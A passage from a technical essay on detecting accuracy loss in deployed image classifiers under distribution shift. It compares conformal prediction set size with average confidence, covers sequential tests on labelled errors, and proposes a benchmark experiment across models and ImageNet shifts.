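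For a team with thousands of inputs a day, 2,200 is not many, but the alarm would give little information about how much accuracy was lost. Brightness corruption also moves ViT-B's mean set size to 1.22, with half the accuracy loss (5.3 points). On ImageNet-A the mean changes by 0.01, so the same test would need about 19,600 inputs to detect a loss of 41.6 points. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-V2, where the mean rises by 0.41, about 105 inputs would be enough even if σ were 1.5.

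Testing every day at the 5% level would also produce about 18 false alarms a year. At the 1% level, the ViT-B alarm needs about 3,200 inputs.

The corresponding figure for average confidence is unknown for this model, but it has an upper limit, because a quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.80 can't have a standard deviation above 0.40. If ViT-B's average confidence fell by 5 points to 0.80, about half as much as its accuracy, the test would need at most about 500 inputs. If the team labelled the inputs, about 100 would be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 84.6% to 74.0%.

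### What to record beside the mean

The mean is a poor summary of the sets, and several cheap numbers recover what it hides.

| Record | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of empty sets | Probabilities so flat that no label reaches the cutoff, while growth in other sets keeps the mean steady |
| Share of single-label sets | A model that has become more certain than it was on source data, or a mix of empty and large sets behind an ordinary mean |
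| Average confidence | Changes that don't cross the cutoff, especially when target coverage is close to accuracy |
| Counts of each predicted label | A model that gives most inputs the same few labels |
| Distance to the training data | Unfamiliar inputs that get one confident label |
| Accuracy on a small random sample with labels | Confident errors and concept change |

The alarms on the unlabelled measures should respond to both rises and falls. A rise in the share of single-label sets can be a warning sign, because the supply-chain models that failed worst during the pandemic had also become more certain. A fall in average confidence with no change in mean set size suggests that the cutoff is at a point where set size responds little to confidence, and that a second threshold, for example at 99%, would be more useful.

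Only the last row can reveal concept change when the inputs stay the same, and its sample has to be random. Labels already collected from the human reviewers in the AWS set-up can't replace a random sample, because the reviewers see only questions with more than one label in the set. A confident error has a single-label set, so it never reaches them. Accuracy on the reviewed questions could therefore hold steady while accuracy on the rest got worse.

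Set size can help in choosing which inputs to label when estimating accuracy. Suppose that in a batch of 2,000 inputs, 75% of the sets hold one label, 20% hold several and 5% are empty, and that the top guess is right in 90%, 50% and 20% of these groups. Overall accuracy is then 78.5%. Labeling 200 inputs at random would estimate it with a standard error of 2.9 points. Labeling 150, 40 and 10 inputs from the three groups reduces the standard error to 2.5 points, and a plain random sample would need about 270 labels to match that. Grouping inputs by confidence could also reduce the error, possibly by more.

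### Monitoring with labels

A team that gets some true labels can monitor accuracy directly. The simplest way is to compare the error rate in each labelled batch with a limit. A sequential test updates the comparison with each new label, and the team can check the result at any time.

For example, ViT-B is wrong on 15.4% of source photographs, and its users might tolerate 16%. Suppose the team wants to detect a rise to 26%, the error rate on ImageNet-V2. The test starts with a score of 1, which is multiplied by 0.26/0.16 = 1.625 after each wrong prediction and by 0.74/0.84 = 0.881 after each correct one. As long as the true error rate is at most 16%, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the error rate rises to 26%, the score reaches 20 after roughly 90 labels on average.

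The guarantee holds for as long as the monitor runs, not just for a single batch, and it requires no assumption about the type of shift. It does require timely labels for a random selection of inputs. For example, if a bank takes a year to learn that a loan is bad, the alarm will be delayed by a year.

Teams with few labels can combine them with unlabelled data to estimate accuracy. Suppose average confidence is 0.80 over 10,000 new inputs. A random 200 of these are labelled, and on them average confidence is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.74, so confidence overstates accuracy by 0.07. Subtracting 0.07 from 0.80 gives an estimated accuracy of 0.73. This estimate is correct on average even if the model is badly calibrated, because the labelled sample corrects for the error in confidence. Better confidence values only make the estimate less noisy. A function of set size could replace confidence here,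 and the better signal would be the one that needed fewer labels for an equally precise estimate.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Comparing set size directly with plain confidence takes little compute. Every statistic except the distance check comes from the same stored probabilities, so a research group needs to run each network only once on each dataset.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
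| Models | ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B, DINOv2-B with a linear classifier, zero-shot CLIP, and boosted trees on business records |
| Harmful shifts | All 19 ImageNet-C corruptions at each severity, ImageNet-V2, Sketch, R and A, and the WILDS datasets |
| Harmless shifts | Changes that leave accuracy within one point of its source value, such as mild changes of lighting or camera |
| Sets | THR, APS and RAPS at 90%, 95% and 99% targets, with frozen thresholds and empty sets counted as zero |
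| Baselines | Average confidence, entropy, DoC, ATC, the nuclear norm, and ATC with the distance check |

The harmless shifts are included to measure false alarms, which the published benchmarks can't measure. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the group should compute the source figures on the 200 classes in each dataset, so that the effect of having fewer labels isn't mistaken for an effect of the shift.

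To test how well each statistic predicts accuracy, the group could fit a curve from the statistic to accuracy on some types of corruption, apply it to other corruptions and to the natural shifts, and report the mean absolute error in percentage points. The group needs to keep whole types of shift out of the fitting, because a curve fitted on blur at severity 3 will do well on blur at severity 4. DoC and ATC also produce estimates without any fitting, so the group should report those separately.

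The other test would measure how well each statistic works as an alarm. For each one, the group would draw many clean batches of 500 inputs and set upper and lower limits that together flag 1% of them. It would then record how often the statistic flags batches with at least 5 points of lost accuracy and how often it flags harmless ones. Both tests should report each model separately, since an average over ResNet-50 and ViT-B would hide the disagreement between them.

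The group should fix the criterion for success in advance. A reasonable one is that adding set size to average confidence in the fitted curve lowers the error on unseen types of shift by at least one point for most of the models. The group should estimate the uncertainty in that gain by resampling types of shift, not individual images, because 50,000 blurred photographs still represent only one type of shift. If set size meets the criterion at the 99% target but not at 90%, a team would keep the 99% target for monitoring only. If it fails at every target and with every score, any team with access to the probabilities can use average confidence or ATC instead.
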